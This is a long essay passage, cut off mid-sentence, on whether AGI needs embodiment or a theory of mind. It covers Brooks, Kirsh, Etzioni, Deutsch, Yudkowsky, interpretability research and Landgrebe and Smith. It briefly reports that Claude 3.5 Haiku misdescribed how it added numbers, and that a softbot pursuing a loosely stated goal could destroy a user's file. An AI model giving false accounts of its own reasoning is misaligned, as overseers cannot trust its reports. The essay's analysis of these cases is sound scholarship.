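More than thirty years before his Moon analogy, Brooks told a story about how researchers can end up building the wrong machine. It appears in *Intelligence without representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991, when he was building small mobile robots at MIT. The researchers have sat inside a working airliner, which gives them better proof that a flying machine can be built than any real pioneer of flight had, but the experience badly misleads them.

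### What the visitors copy

It is the 1890s, and artificial flight is the glamorous subject in science and venture capital. A time machine takes a group of flight researchers to the 1980s for a few hours, all of which they spend in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return knowing that flight is possible on a grand scale and try to duplicate what they saw. They make great progress on seats and double-pane windows, and they think they will be close to success once they work out how the strange plastics were made.

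The visitors later divide into specialist groups, because their fellow passengers told them that Boeing employed over 6,000 people to build such an aeroplane. The seat group uses solid steel. Somebody suggests steel tubes to save weight, but the others answer that weight can't be a problem because such a big, heavy aeroplane obviously flew. Nobody saw the cockpit, so they reason out what a pilot must need, including a glass floor to see where to land. They also give up aerodynamics, because none of the passengers they questioned knew anything about it.

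The 747 is a sound existence proof that a machine like it can fly. But it doesn't show the visitors which of its features keep it in the air, and they copy the ones they happened to see.

Brooks doesn't spell out much of the comparison with AI, but the rest of his paper makes it fairly clear. The cabin corresponds to what people notice about their own minds, such as reasoning, planning and talking. AI researchers copied these and left out perception and movement. For example, a programmer might tell a program that people can sit and stand on chairs, and the program could then work out how somebody might reach a hanging banana. But much of the problem is recognising a real chair, which has a shape and a position, and perhaps a coat over the back. The programmer had already done that part, which left, in Brooks's words, "little for the AI programs to do but search".

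The steel seats stand for the field's specialities. Researchers on planning assumed that researchers on vision would one day supply a tidy list of the objects in a room, but nobody had checked whether this was possible. The passengers who know no aerodynamics are like people who see and walk well but can't explain how, so asking them about intelligence makes its hardest parts seem almost absent.

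The story is funny because we know what keeps a 747 in the air. In 1987 nobody, including Brooks, knew the equivalent for minds, so the story can show that researchers might have been copying the wrong things, but not that they were. Brooks's visitors are also rather unobservant. From a window seat they could have seen that the wings don't flap, that the engines hang separately beneath them, and that hinged surfaces move when the aeroplane banks. Wilbur Wright learned a good deal from watching buzzards, although he had less to observe.

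### Robots in layers

Brooks proposed instead building complete robots from the start, however simple. An early one, called Allen, sensed its surroundings with sonar. Its lowest layer of control kept it from hitting things by stopping it before a collision and moving it away from anything that came near. The second layer made it wander, choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so. The third picked out a distant place and steered towards it. Each layer connected the sensors to the wheels by itself, so the robot did something sensible as soon as the first was finished. A higher layer could override the signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still dodged people's legs as it crossed the room. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. Allen had no central map of the room or list of objects in it.

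Critics often took Brooks to oppose any internal representation of the world. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he called that criticism "invalid" and said his robots could contain partial models. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) also admitted that neither his approach nor the older one seemed close to human-level intelligence.

Brooks began with insect-like behaviour because of how long evolution had spent on each stage, an argument the NeuroAI paper repeated in 2022. By his dates, single-celled life began 3.5 billion years ago, insects appeared 450 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago. Because evolution took about 3 billion years to produce insects and far less time to get from insects to humans, he inferred that language and reason must be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

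But the order in which evolution produced these abilities is another feature of the natural example, and Brooks's own story is a warning against assuming that such features matter. Aircraft designers didn't have to build a flying insect before they built a passenger plane. Intelligence may depend on perception and movement, or they may only have evolved first.

### Today the earwig

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, accepted a good part of Brooks's case in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), published alongside Brooks's paper. He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without thinking if it can tell from its surroundings what to do next. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A piece fits or it doesn't, a correct move never spoils a later one, and a player who can't decide can try the piece. The player needs a trained eye and hardly any planning.

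Much of what people do depends on information that isn't in their immediate surroundings. To serve tea, Kirsh pointed out, you have to know how many people are coming, put out enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. Reflexes might handle pouring and stirring, but a sensor in the kitchen can't detect guests who aren't there. His other examples were predicting what another person will do, preparing for a danger that is out of sight, and taking advice from someone who sees things from a different position. He thought a creature needs concepts for these tasks, meaning that it can pick out a property that several things share and consider whether other things have it too.

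He also doubted that reflexes would carry over to new tasks. One of the laboratory's robots collected drink cans. If it finds a can by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface, the same reflex won't help it find a coffee cup.

Kirsh complained that Brooks was treating success with simple creatures as evidence about complicated ones, much as Dreyfus had complained about other AI researchers. Kirsh also offered another explanation of the evolutionary dates. Once people had language, they could store what they learned and teach it to their children, and culture spreads information much faster than genes do. Human abilities may therefore have grown quickly because language sped up learning, even if reasoning is hard to build. This weakens Brooks's inference considerably, although it doesn't explain why language itself took so long to appear.

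### A robot called Rodney

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for studying complete agents in real environments. He agreed for the sake of argument that researchers should study such agents. But an operating system is also a real environment, which is enormous, is constantly changed by other users, and contains more than any program can know.

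He and his students built a "softbot", or software robot, named Rodney that worked in the Unix operating system. It acted by issuing commands and perceived by reading their output. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe one problem this raised, which an insect-like robot that avoids walls would never have revealed. Suppose a user asks the softbot to find the file called "core-dump". If the goal is carelessly stated, the softbot could satisfy it by renaming the user's paper "core-dump", and if the user then asks it to delete that file, the paper is lost. The group therefore gave Rodney a separate kind of goal, to find something out without changing it.

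Software was also cheap, and other laboratories could repeat the experiments. It let researchers avoid what Etzioni and colleagues called "thorny, but peripheral" issues, such as noisy sensors and the shapes of objects. Brooks thought those issues were most of the problem. He and Etzioni both had the human mind as proof that intelligence was possible, but its existence didn't show which of its abilities were essential, like a plane's wings, and which were incidental, like its seats.

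Etzioni's choice of environment has held up much better than his group's method. Today's AI agents do much of their work by issuing the same sort of commands as Rodney, and companies train them in software partly for the reasons he gave. But his group described more than forty Unix commands to Rodney by hand, in a special logical notation, whereas a language model learns about commands from text.

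### Language models as cabin-builders

Language models are the best test of Brooks's story so far, because their makers started almost entirely from text, the equivalent of the cabin. Text is a visible product of intelligence. It records what people concluded and said, but leaves out nearly all the seeing, balancing and grasping they were doing at the time. Language models can converse, write working programs and prove theorems without first learning to cross a room, whereas Brooks's account implies that copying text should have reproduced only superficial features of intelligence, like copying a 747's seats without learning how it flies.

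Brooks expected language and reason to become manageable only after a machine could perceive and act. Engineers instead made much progress on language and reason first, which on one reading refutes his application of the story.

The copying probably worked because of how the engineers did it. The visitors looked round for a few hours and then built each part by hand, according to what they thought it was. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network over trillions of words until it predicts them well, with whatever internal arrangement makes that possible. Suppose the visitors had brought home a million hours of recordings from the cabin and had to build a device that predicted the next second of each. The device would predict better if it reflected something of how aeroplanes bank and what happens to them in rough air, so it might come to include some aerodynamics.

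Brooks's criticism of hand-made abstractions has held up much better than his order of construction. He objected that researchers did the difficult part themselves by deciding in advance what counted as a chair. The systems that succeeded learn such distinctions from data, and they descend from the work of neural network researchers, then known as "connectionists". Brooks teased this group in the story, where a few of them glimpse an engine with its cover off and can think of little else.

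Somebody who sides with Brooks can reply that language models depend on bodies indirectly, through the people who wrote the text they learn from. Those people learned by seeing and touching things, and their sentences are full of that knowledge, for example that a dropped glass breaks. I think this is right, and it saves the claim that bodies were needed somewhere in the history of intelligence, but not the claim that each machine must have one before it can reason.

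### Loading the dishwasher

The other reading starts from what the machines still do badly. In June 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a set of videos in which objects behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen or passing through a solid wall. Infants notice such impossible events in their first year. People scored close to 100 per cent, while most of the AI models tested did no better than guessing. Later models may well have improved, but a result like this helps Brooks because it concerns a gap in understanding and not just clumsiness.

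Most of the other evidence is about how clumsy humanoid robots are. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried an early version of NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher while a person in a headset controlled it remotely. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, called the early reviews "damning" and predicted that such robots would be "all demo and very little product" that year. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators.

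Brooks claimed that the higher skills depend on the lower ones. A system that can prove a theorem but can't load a dishwasher is evidence against him, because it suggests that the two are fairly separate. It would support his claim only if lacking a body also damaged the system's reasoning, as IntPhys 2 suggests it might. And if AGI means a machine that can do intellectual work, a system that can't load a dishwasher could still qualify.

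Engineers have also begun to add the lower skills to the higher ones. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained its RT-2 model on text and pictures from the web before it learned from robot data. RT-2 succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar situations, against 32 per cent for its predecessor. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, which started from a similar model and tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though with plenty of mistakes. It first puts the next step, such as picking up a plate, into words and then works out the movements. Kirsh had predicted that any plausible household robot would need symbols at least some of the time. Long before these models, Brooks said in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that everyone was using some variation of his method at the bottom level, including on the Mars Pathfinder mission, and keeping the old approach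 on top.

Brooks's recent argument about hands is closer to the original story than any of this. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes companies that hope to teach robots by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, he notes, and a video records none of what they detect. A person with numb fingertips can still see a match but takes about four times as long to pick it up and light it. Like the visitors, the companies are learning from the part of the skill they can see.

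This version is stronger than the one from 1987 because Brooks can name what is missing and explain why the data can't supply it. A video of a hand contains very little information about force, whereas text contains a great deal of reasoning. Even so, some skills need less touch than he suggests. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, though moving a cup is much easier than striking a match.

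Investors are betting heavily against Brooks. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reached a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reports Brooks's prediction that the successful robots of fifteen years from now will have wheels and several arms, though people will still call them humanoid. In March 2025 Huang said that capable humanoids were a few years away, whereas Brooks thought even the first profitable ones with minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. If robots that learned mainly from video can strike matches by 2030, Brooks will have been wrong twice in his use of the 747 analogy.

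## Skyscrapers that learn to fly: must understanding come first?

Brooks's visitors built the wrong things because they didn't know what keeps an aeroplane in the air. The physicist David Deutsch thinks AI researchers have the same problem, and that engineering won't help until someone works out what general intelligence is. In "Creative blocks", a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he compared hoping for AGI without a detailed understanding of how it works to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) singles out this line.

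Deutsch is quite sure that AGI is possible. In an abridged version of the essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a computer could emulate a brain. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) remarks that he could simply have pointed out that brains already have general intelligence. But his argument also answers people who accept that brains think yet doubt that silicon could.

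He wrote that by 2012 the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

### Why the year after 1999 was 2000

Deutsch blames bad philosophy, because he thinks most AI researchers assume that minds learn by induction, which means observing many cases and extending the pattern to new ones. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that anybody learns this way. Popper held that people guess at explanations, because evidence can't supply them, and then use evidence to look for errors in their guesses. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) calls theories "bold conjectures" for this reason.

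David Deutsch's example in "Creative blocks" is the calendar. For decades, every year he saw on one began with 19. He wasn't surprised when years started to begin with 20, because he knew how calendars work. He also knew that the next year to begin with 19 would be 19000, although he had never seen a five-digit year.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, includes the objection that Deutsch learned about calendars from parents and teachers, which is also past experience. The objection is fair, and it shows that his example refutes only a very simple kind of induction. Text from before 1999 mentions the year 2000 many thousands of times, so a language model trained on it would also predict that 2000 follows 1999. Deutsch can still answer that somebody had to invent the calendar.

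He defines creativity as the ability to create new explanations, and thinks people have it and apes don't. Good explanations, he says, are hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld. If Demeter were angry instead of sad, the myth would explain winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary, because changing the tilt changes the predictions. It also implies, without further assumptions, that Australians have winter in July.

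*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) connects this idea to deep learning by proposing that the brain has two learning systems. One works much like a deep network and probably handles most perception and movement. The other produces hard-to-vary explanations, and according to the paper, reproducing it is a key challenge in building AGI.

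Deutsch's best argument for putting understanding first is about specifications. A programmer who wants to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit can say exactly which outputs would be right. But if he wants a new explanation of dark matter, he can't list the acceptable outputs, because he would have to think of the explanations himself, and then the program's wouldn't be new. Deutsch concludes that the programmer needs a theory of what creating an explanation involves, or in the terms used earlier, an understanding of the principles. He considers this a problem for philosophy, not neurophysiology, so he doesn't expect studying the brain to supply the theory.

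Deutsch also thinks the theory may be short. If humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information responsible must fit into the fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, so "just a single idea" may be missing. One reader replied that this would help only somebody who already knew how to build a chimpanzee. The argument also works against Deutsch's main claim. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago, and for most of the time since then nobody thought about epistemology. If natural selection produced the missing idea by accident, a computer search might find it too.

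### Goertzel's three reasons

Goertzel answered Deutsch in "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet" (2012). He agreed that AGI is possible but thought it hadn't been built for more ordinary reasons: computers had been too weak, AGI research had received very little money, and the parts of a mind are hard to fit together.

He put most weight on the third. He argued that evolution has adapted the brain's many structures to one another, much as it has the body's organs. A researcher who builds a good memory or a good planner separately may therefore see little sign of general intelligence until all the parts work together. This would explain why AGI projects had so little to show, but the explanation is slightly too convenient, since a project that was never going to work would also have little to show.

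Later events support Goertzel about computers and money. Companies spent far more money, used far more computing power, and got much more capable systems without the philosophical breakthrough Deutsch had asked for. But they did it by training large networks mainly to predict text, rather than by assembling specialised parts as Goertzel had in mind. The same network learned to translate, summarise and write programs.

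### Birds that "magically fly"

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) argues for the need for understanding by recounting a conversation. A man with no technical background recommended neural networks to Yudkowsky because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't be what makes the network work. The man then suggested duplicating a brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky said it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly". He said that a concept of lift lets you see how something might fly without being exactly like a bird.

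He goes on to list five plans that he had heard for building AI:

- Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complex enough to be intelligent.
- Program in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
- Evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

He says all five are attractive because they let people believe they can build AI without knowing how intelligence works. He grants that this belief isn't always false, because scanning and evolution would eventually succeed, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He doesn't claim that the other three would succeed.

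The post makes two claims. The first is that building without understanding is unlikely to work. Yudkowsky gives the example of alchemists, who memorised endless facts about acids but never made gold. He says that understanding chemistry later made the work much easier and gave scientists a better idea of what was possible. The second claim is that success without understanding would be bad, because nobody could predict how such an AI would behave. For all its builder knew, it might "go out and slaughter orphans". If a network that nobody understands works well, that is evidence against the first claim but not the second, which it gives people more reason to worry about.

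Some early readers doubted the first claim. The economist Robin Hanson commented that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often insights come. Another commenter, Will Pearson, expected AI might involve a lot of adjusting parameters without anyone knowing why the resulting values worked. This is a fairly good description of deep learning, which became dominant several years later.

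### The argument over what he meant

In 2023, commenters on Pope's critique of Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the 2008 post had been wrong. One took the remark about birds as a claim that nobody can build a capable machine without the right theory, and thought deep learning had refuted it. He also used the same analogy to argue the reverse, that people can hardly arrive at a concept of lift if all they have seen is a magical bird. They first need to watch many different things fly and experiment with them.

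Another commenter thought the post was mainly about danger. When the man praised neural networks for solving problems, Yudkowsky didn't deny that they did, but said it was bad not to know how. Other defenders pointed out that training a modern network takes enormous amounts of data and computation, so perhaps it is hard to build intelligence without understanding it.

Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with this defence, because he never said that neural networks couldn't work. But he listed them among the plans he wouldn't vouch for, along with waiting for the internet to wake up. In another post from about the same time, he complained that people had been marketing neural networks as revolutionary for thirty years, though he added that their failure so far didn't prove anything in particular. A reader in 2008 would reasonably have concluded that he expected little from them. In a 2023 TED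 talk, he described engineers nudging huge tables of numbers until they "inexplicably start working". By then he accepted that the method works, and he was more worried about the consequences.

### A builder that understood nothing

Evolution is the obvious counterexample to the claim that making a mind requires understanding minds. Yudkowsky accepts this counterexample, and Deutsch has no reason to reject it, since he thinks evolution creates knowledge by variation and selection, much as people do by conjecture and criticism.

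A search that understands nothing needs something that can vary, a way to measure success, and enough trials. The measure must also reward partial success. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this in 1986 with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, the number of possible strings is:

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

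A computer that tried a billion strings a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to try every possible string. Dawkins's program started with a random string, made copies with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was closest to the line and copied that one again. In his first run, it reached the line in 43 generations. He admitted that the program's fixed target was unrealistic, because natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction.

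The number of trials needed also depends on how new candidates arise. A commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* complained that Yudkowsky made evolution sound slower than it is. Citing the physicist David MacKay, he said sexual reproduction speeds up the search in proportion to the square root of the genome's length. For a genome of 100 million units, the search would be 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth.

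Adding floors to a skyscraper can meet only one of these requirements, the number of trials, and only if the developer can afford them. Only the height varies, and nobody measures flight. Measuring it would not help, because a hundred-storey building is no closer to flying than a bungalow.

Training a neural network meets all three. The weights can vary, the error measures success, and the network gets an enormous number of examples. Engineers also have a great advantage over natural selection, because they can calculate which way to change each weight. Take a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as w changes:

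2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The slope is negative, so increasing w reduces the error. If the procedure moves w by a tenth of the slope, from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and backpropagation finds the slopes for all of them in one pass. Training a model this way takes calculus and a lot of engineering, but nobody has to know why 6 is the right answer.

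With this advantage, the search takes far less computation. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, some 200 trillion times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4.

Evolution's success may also make such searches look easier than they are. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only intelligent creatures can ask how they evolved. Even if intelligence evolves on one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks will be living on a planet where it did. Evolution shows that a mind can arise without a designer who understands it, but not that a search of reasonable size will produce a mind.

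Deutsch's argument about specifications is a better objection because it concerns how to measure success. One sympathetic reader doubted that anyone could evolve an explanation of dark matter, since the search would need some way to tell which wrong theories were nearly right. Language models avoid this problem by training on an easier measure, the error in predicting text. Deutsch's comparison holds if that error can keep falling without bringing a model closer to explaining things, just as a skyscraper can keep getting taller without getting closer to flying. It fails if predicting text well enough requires the ability to explain things. Working out who committed the crime does make the last page of a detective story easier to predict, but somebody has already written that page. A network could learn to predict every published explanation without producing a new one.

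### Maize and foxes

Breeders have relied on this kind of search for thousands of years. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oilier kernels, starting with 163 ears. Each season he and his successors planted seed from the oiliest ears. The kernels were less than 5 per cent oil at the start and about 20 per cent after a hundred generations. When Hopkins began, hardly anyone knew of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which biologists rediscovered in 1900.

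Breeding can change behaviour too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began a long experiment in which he and his colleagues bred foxes for tameness. After some decades they had foxes that wagged their tails and sought human company, although nobody had worked out which changes in the brain were needed. Some also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for. (The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms, and researchers now dispute how many of these traits they already had.)

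The foxes are good evidence for Yudkowsky's second claim, because the breeders got the behaviour they measured along with traits they hadn't selected for. Floppy ears are harmless, but an unintended trait in a powerful AI might not be. Breeding is weaker evidence than evolution that people can make minds without understanding them, because Belyaev began with an animal that already had a working brain, much as Smeaton began with a working steam engine.

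Training starts with random weights, so in one respect it is closer to evolution. But the training examples contain much that people have already worked out. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch suspected that programs which appeared to evolve walking robots owed their success to knowledge the programmers had supplied. He could say something similar about language models, whose knowledge comes largely from human authors.

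### How much the growers know

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describe modern AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as something engineers grow rather than craft. They compare these engineers, who can read every weight in a model but mostly can't explain its answers, to biologists who have a person's complete DNA sequence but can't read their character from it. The blog post *Do we understand how neural networks work?* makes a similar distinction. Its author can write down the equation for training a network and knows what problem the training solves, but has very little idea what the solution is.

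Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel disagree with this way of talking in their preprint "Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism". They have a point, since people designed the network's layers and can follow every arithmetical step. But someone can follow each step of a calculation without seeing what it achieves. An engineer who knows every multiplication in a model may still be unable to say whether it will give the same answer to a reworded question, which is the sort of thing Yudkowsky and Soares want to know.

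Researchers in interpretability, who try to work out what a network's internal activity does, have made some progress. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features connected with Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with Californian ones, it answered "Sacramento", as they expected. This is good evidence that they had found part of the real mechanism. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tested. Even for short prompts it captured only a fraction of the computation, and interpreting the results took hours of human work.

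Other results from 2025 are more mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into features that people can name. The tool was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical method, and the team gave the tool lower priority. In November OpenAI described small models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero. Researchers could trace the whole mechanism for simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in a program. These models were much easier to understand than ordinary ones, but far less capable than the leading systems.

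Researchers can explain some individual behaviours of large models and almost fully explain a few simple behaviours in small ones. Nobody can yet explain a leading model the way an aircraft engineer can explain an aircraft. In 2026, Biderman and colleagues were still asking for a predictive theory of training. Yet companies had already built systems that write working software and prove theorems without understanding those systems in detail or having a general theory of intelligence, so neither was necessary to build them.

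### GPT-8 and quantum gravity

Deutsch can accept all this and still maintain that nobody has begun to build AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as programs the two are opposites. An ordinary AI has to do what its makers want, whereas an AGI in Deutsch's sense would be a person, free to reject its instructions and choose its own problems.

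Deutsch makes a similar distinction about animals. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel suggests that a cat shows some creativity when it works out that it can open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch replies that the cat is running an amazingly sophisticated inborn program that can also handle situations no cat has met before. He says that telling a scary story round a campfire takes a much less sophisticated program, but it is creative and no animal can do it.

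The difficulty with this reply is that people run programs too, by Deutsch's own account of computation. To show that the cat isn't creative, he needs a detectable difference between its program and ours. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, he uses skyscrapers to explain the difference. He argues that if new ideas only recombined old ones, a skyscraper would contain nothing that our ancestors didn't have when they were banging rocks together. But he admits he has no theory of how creativity works, so he has to judge it by what it produces.

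Deutsch spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

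In its report on the conversation, Windows Central objects that the model might be hopeless at other subjects. This objection matters less to Deutsch than to most people, because he thinks creating explanations takes the same ability in every subject.

His answer is to his credit, since a follower of Popper should be able to say what would prove him wrong. If GPT-8 passed the test and OpenAI still couldn't explain how it thinks, people would have built an AGI without first understanding it. The claim behind the skyscraper comparison would then be false by his own standard.

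However, the test relies partly on the model's account of itself, which may be untrue. The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku also watched it add 36 and 59. It used two processes at once, one to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model could likewise invent a convincing story about how it came to care about quantum gravity, and researchers would need much better interpretability methods to check it.

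Smaller discoveries are easier to reconcile with Deutsch's view. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a mathematical question about sixty years old. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked the result. This counts against the view that such systems can only repeat what they have read. But Paul Erdős had posed the question and Price had put it to the model, and Deutsch thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. By that standard, a model could solve every problem people gave it and still not be an AGI, even though it would have done much of the intellectual work most people want an AGI to do.

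## Can a mind be engineered without a mathematical model of it?

Deutsch expects people to build a mind once somebody explains how minds create explanations. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think nobody will ever have a theory of the mind that an engineer could use. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons and compare it to a perpetual-motion machine.

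Their argument has four steps:

1. To build an artificial version of a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. The human mind, together with the body it depends on, is a complex system.
4. Therefore nobody can build AGI.

A model is adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the job. The argument so far has a gap, because a machine might be intelligent without being a version of a human mind. The book fills this gap by claiming that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, quotes this claim in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

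An earlier version of the argument, in Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), held that AGI is impossible because it would have to be able to hold a conversation, and no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible. ChatGPT made this harder to defend. Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that chatbots react to what people type but can't sustain a psychologically demanding conversation, and that nobody could collect enough training material because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. But the number of possible conversations shows only that a machine can't memorise them all. Chess has something like 10¹²⁰ possible games, and programs play it superbly without having seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

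The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world*, it also adds material on practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith think no training data for this kind of intelligence could ever exist.

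### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. Their examples, from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, are the solar system, a toaster and a car radio. They give complex systems seven properties:

- They change over time and acquire new kinds of parts, as a language acquires words.
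- Their parts interact in irregular ways that nobody can reproduce exactly, as in the stock market.
- Several forces act in them at once and may affect one another.
- They are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages don't reveal how a single case will turn out.
- They are driven by a source of energy, so they don't settle into equilibrium.
- They depend on their surroundings and have no fixed boundary.
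- They are chaotic, so differences too small to measure can change what happens later.

The authors define a machine as a logic system that people plan and build to behave in an intended way. By this definition an aircraft is a logic system, although the air it flies through is complex. But they also say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex, and an aircraft in flight is driven by a source of energy. They address this problem for refrigerators, which are also driven, by saying that it doesn't matter to a refrigerator's main function.

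That answer works less well for aircraft, some of which rely on turbulence to fly well. Many gliders have zigzag tape on the wing to make the air near the surface turbulent, because turbulent air follows the wing's curve better than smooth air. Some engineers also classify their own products differently. *Engineering Resilient Complex Systems* (Punzo, Tewari and colleagues, 2020) describes complex engineered systems as continuously evolving and adapting to their environment.

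Rapaport complains that the book makes complex systems unpredictable almost by definition. If he is right, the claim that nobody can model them is trivial, and the book needs to show that the mind is such a system.

In their latest paper they put most weight on non-ergodicity, and illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he started with. Suppose everybody starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds:

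average over all possible outcomes: £100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £13,150

a player with 50 wins and 50 losses: £100 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ £0.52

In this gamble, a few enormous winners pull up the average, while the typical player is ruined. The example shows that averages can mislead, but also that mathematics can describe a non-ergodic process well. The authors accept that real complex systems are much harder to describe than this gamble. They are more worried that the world keeps changing, so that a network trained on one range of cases will later be used on another. Low error in training then does not guarantee good performance. They are right, but engineers often have to work without such a guarantee.

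### Designing for turbulent air

Turbulent air is a good test of the claim that engineers need a predictive model. Physicists have had the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of air since the 1840s, but no general formula for solving them. In turbulent flow, large eddies break into smaller and smaller ones, and tiny disturbances soon change the whole pattern. Szczęch (2024), in *Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith, Why Machines Will Never Rule The World*, notes that Landgrebe and Smith's book has an appendix on turbulence, which they call one of the simplest complex systems.

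Computers can't simply calculate every eddy either. The difficulty depends on the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = air density × speed × length ÷ viscosity

An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of about 5 × 10⁷. The number of points a full simulation must track grows roughly as the 9/4 power of this number, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ points for the wing. That is thousands of times more than the largest simulations of turbulence have used. Designers therefore calculate the average flow and approximate the effect of the eddies with formulas whose constants are fitted to experiments.

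Aircraft engineers also test models in wind tunnels, as the Wrights did. At speeds well below that of sound, air flows in the same pattern around a small model and a full-sized wing if their Reynolds numbers match. A model at one-twentieth scale, in ordinary air at the same speed, has only a twentieth of the wing's Reynolds number. In the early 1920s American engineers solved this by putting a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and compressing the air to 20 atmospheres, which made it 20 times as dense. They could measure the airflow without solving the equations of fluid motion, but they needed those equations to know that the measurements would apply to a real aircraft.

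Gusts are another problem, because nobody can predict each one that an aircraft will meet. Designers instead estimate how much load a strong gust would put on the wings. For a sudden upward gust, a simple formula is:

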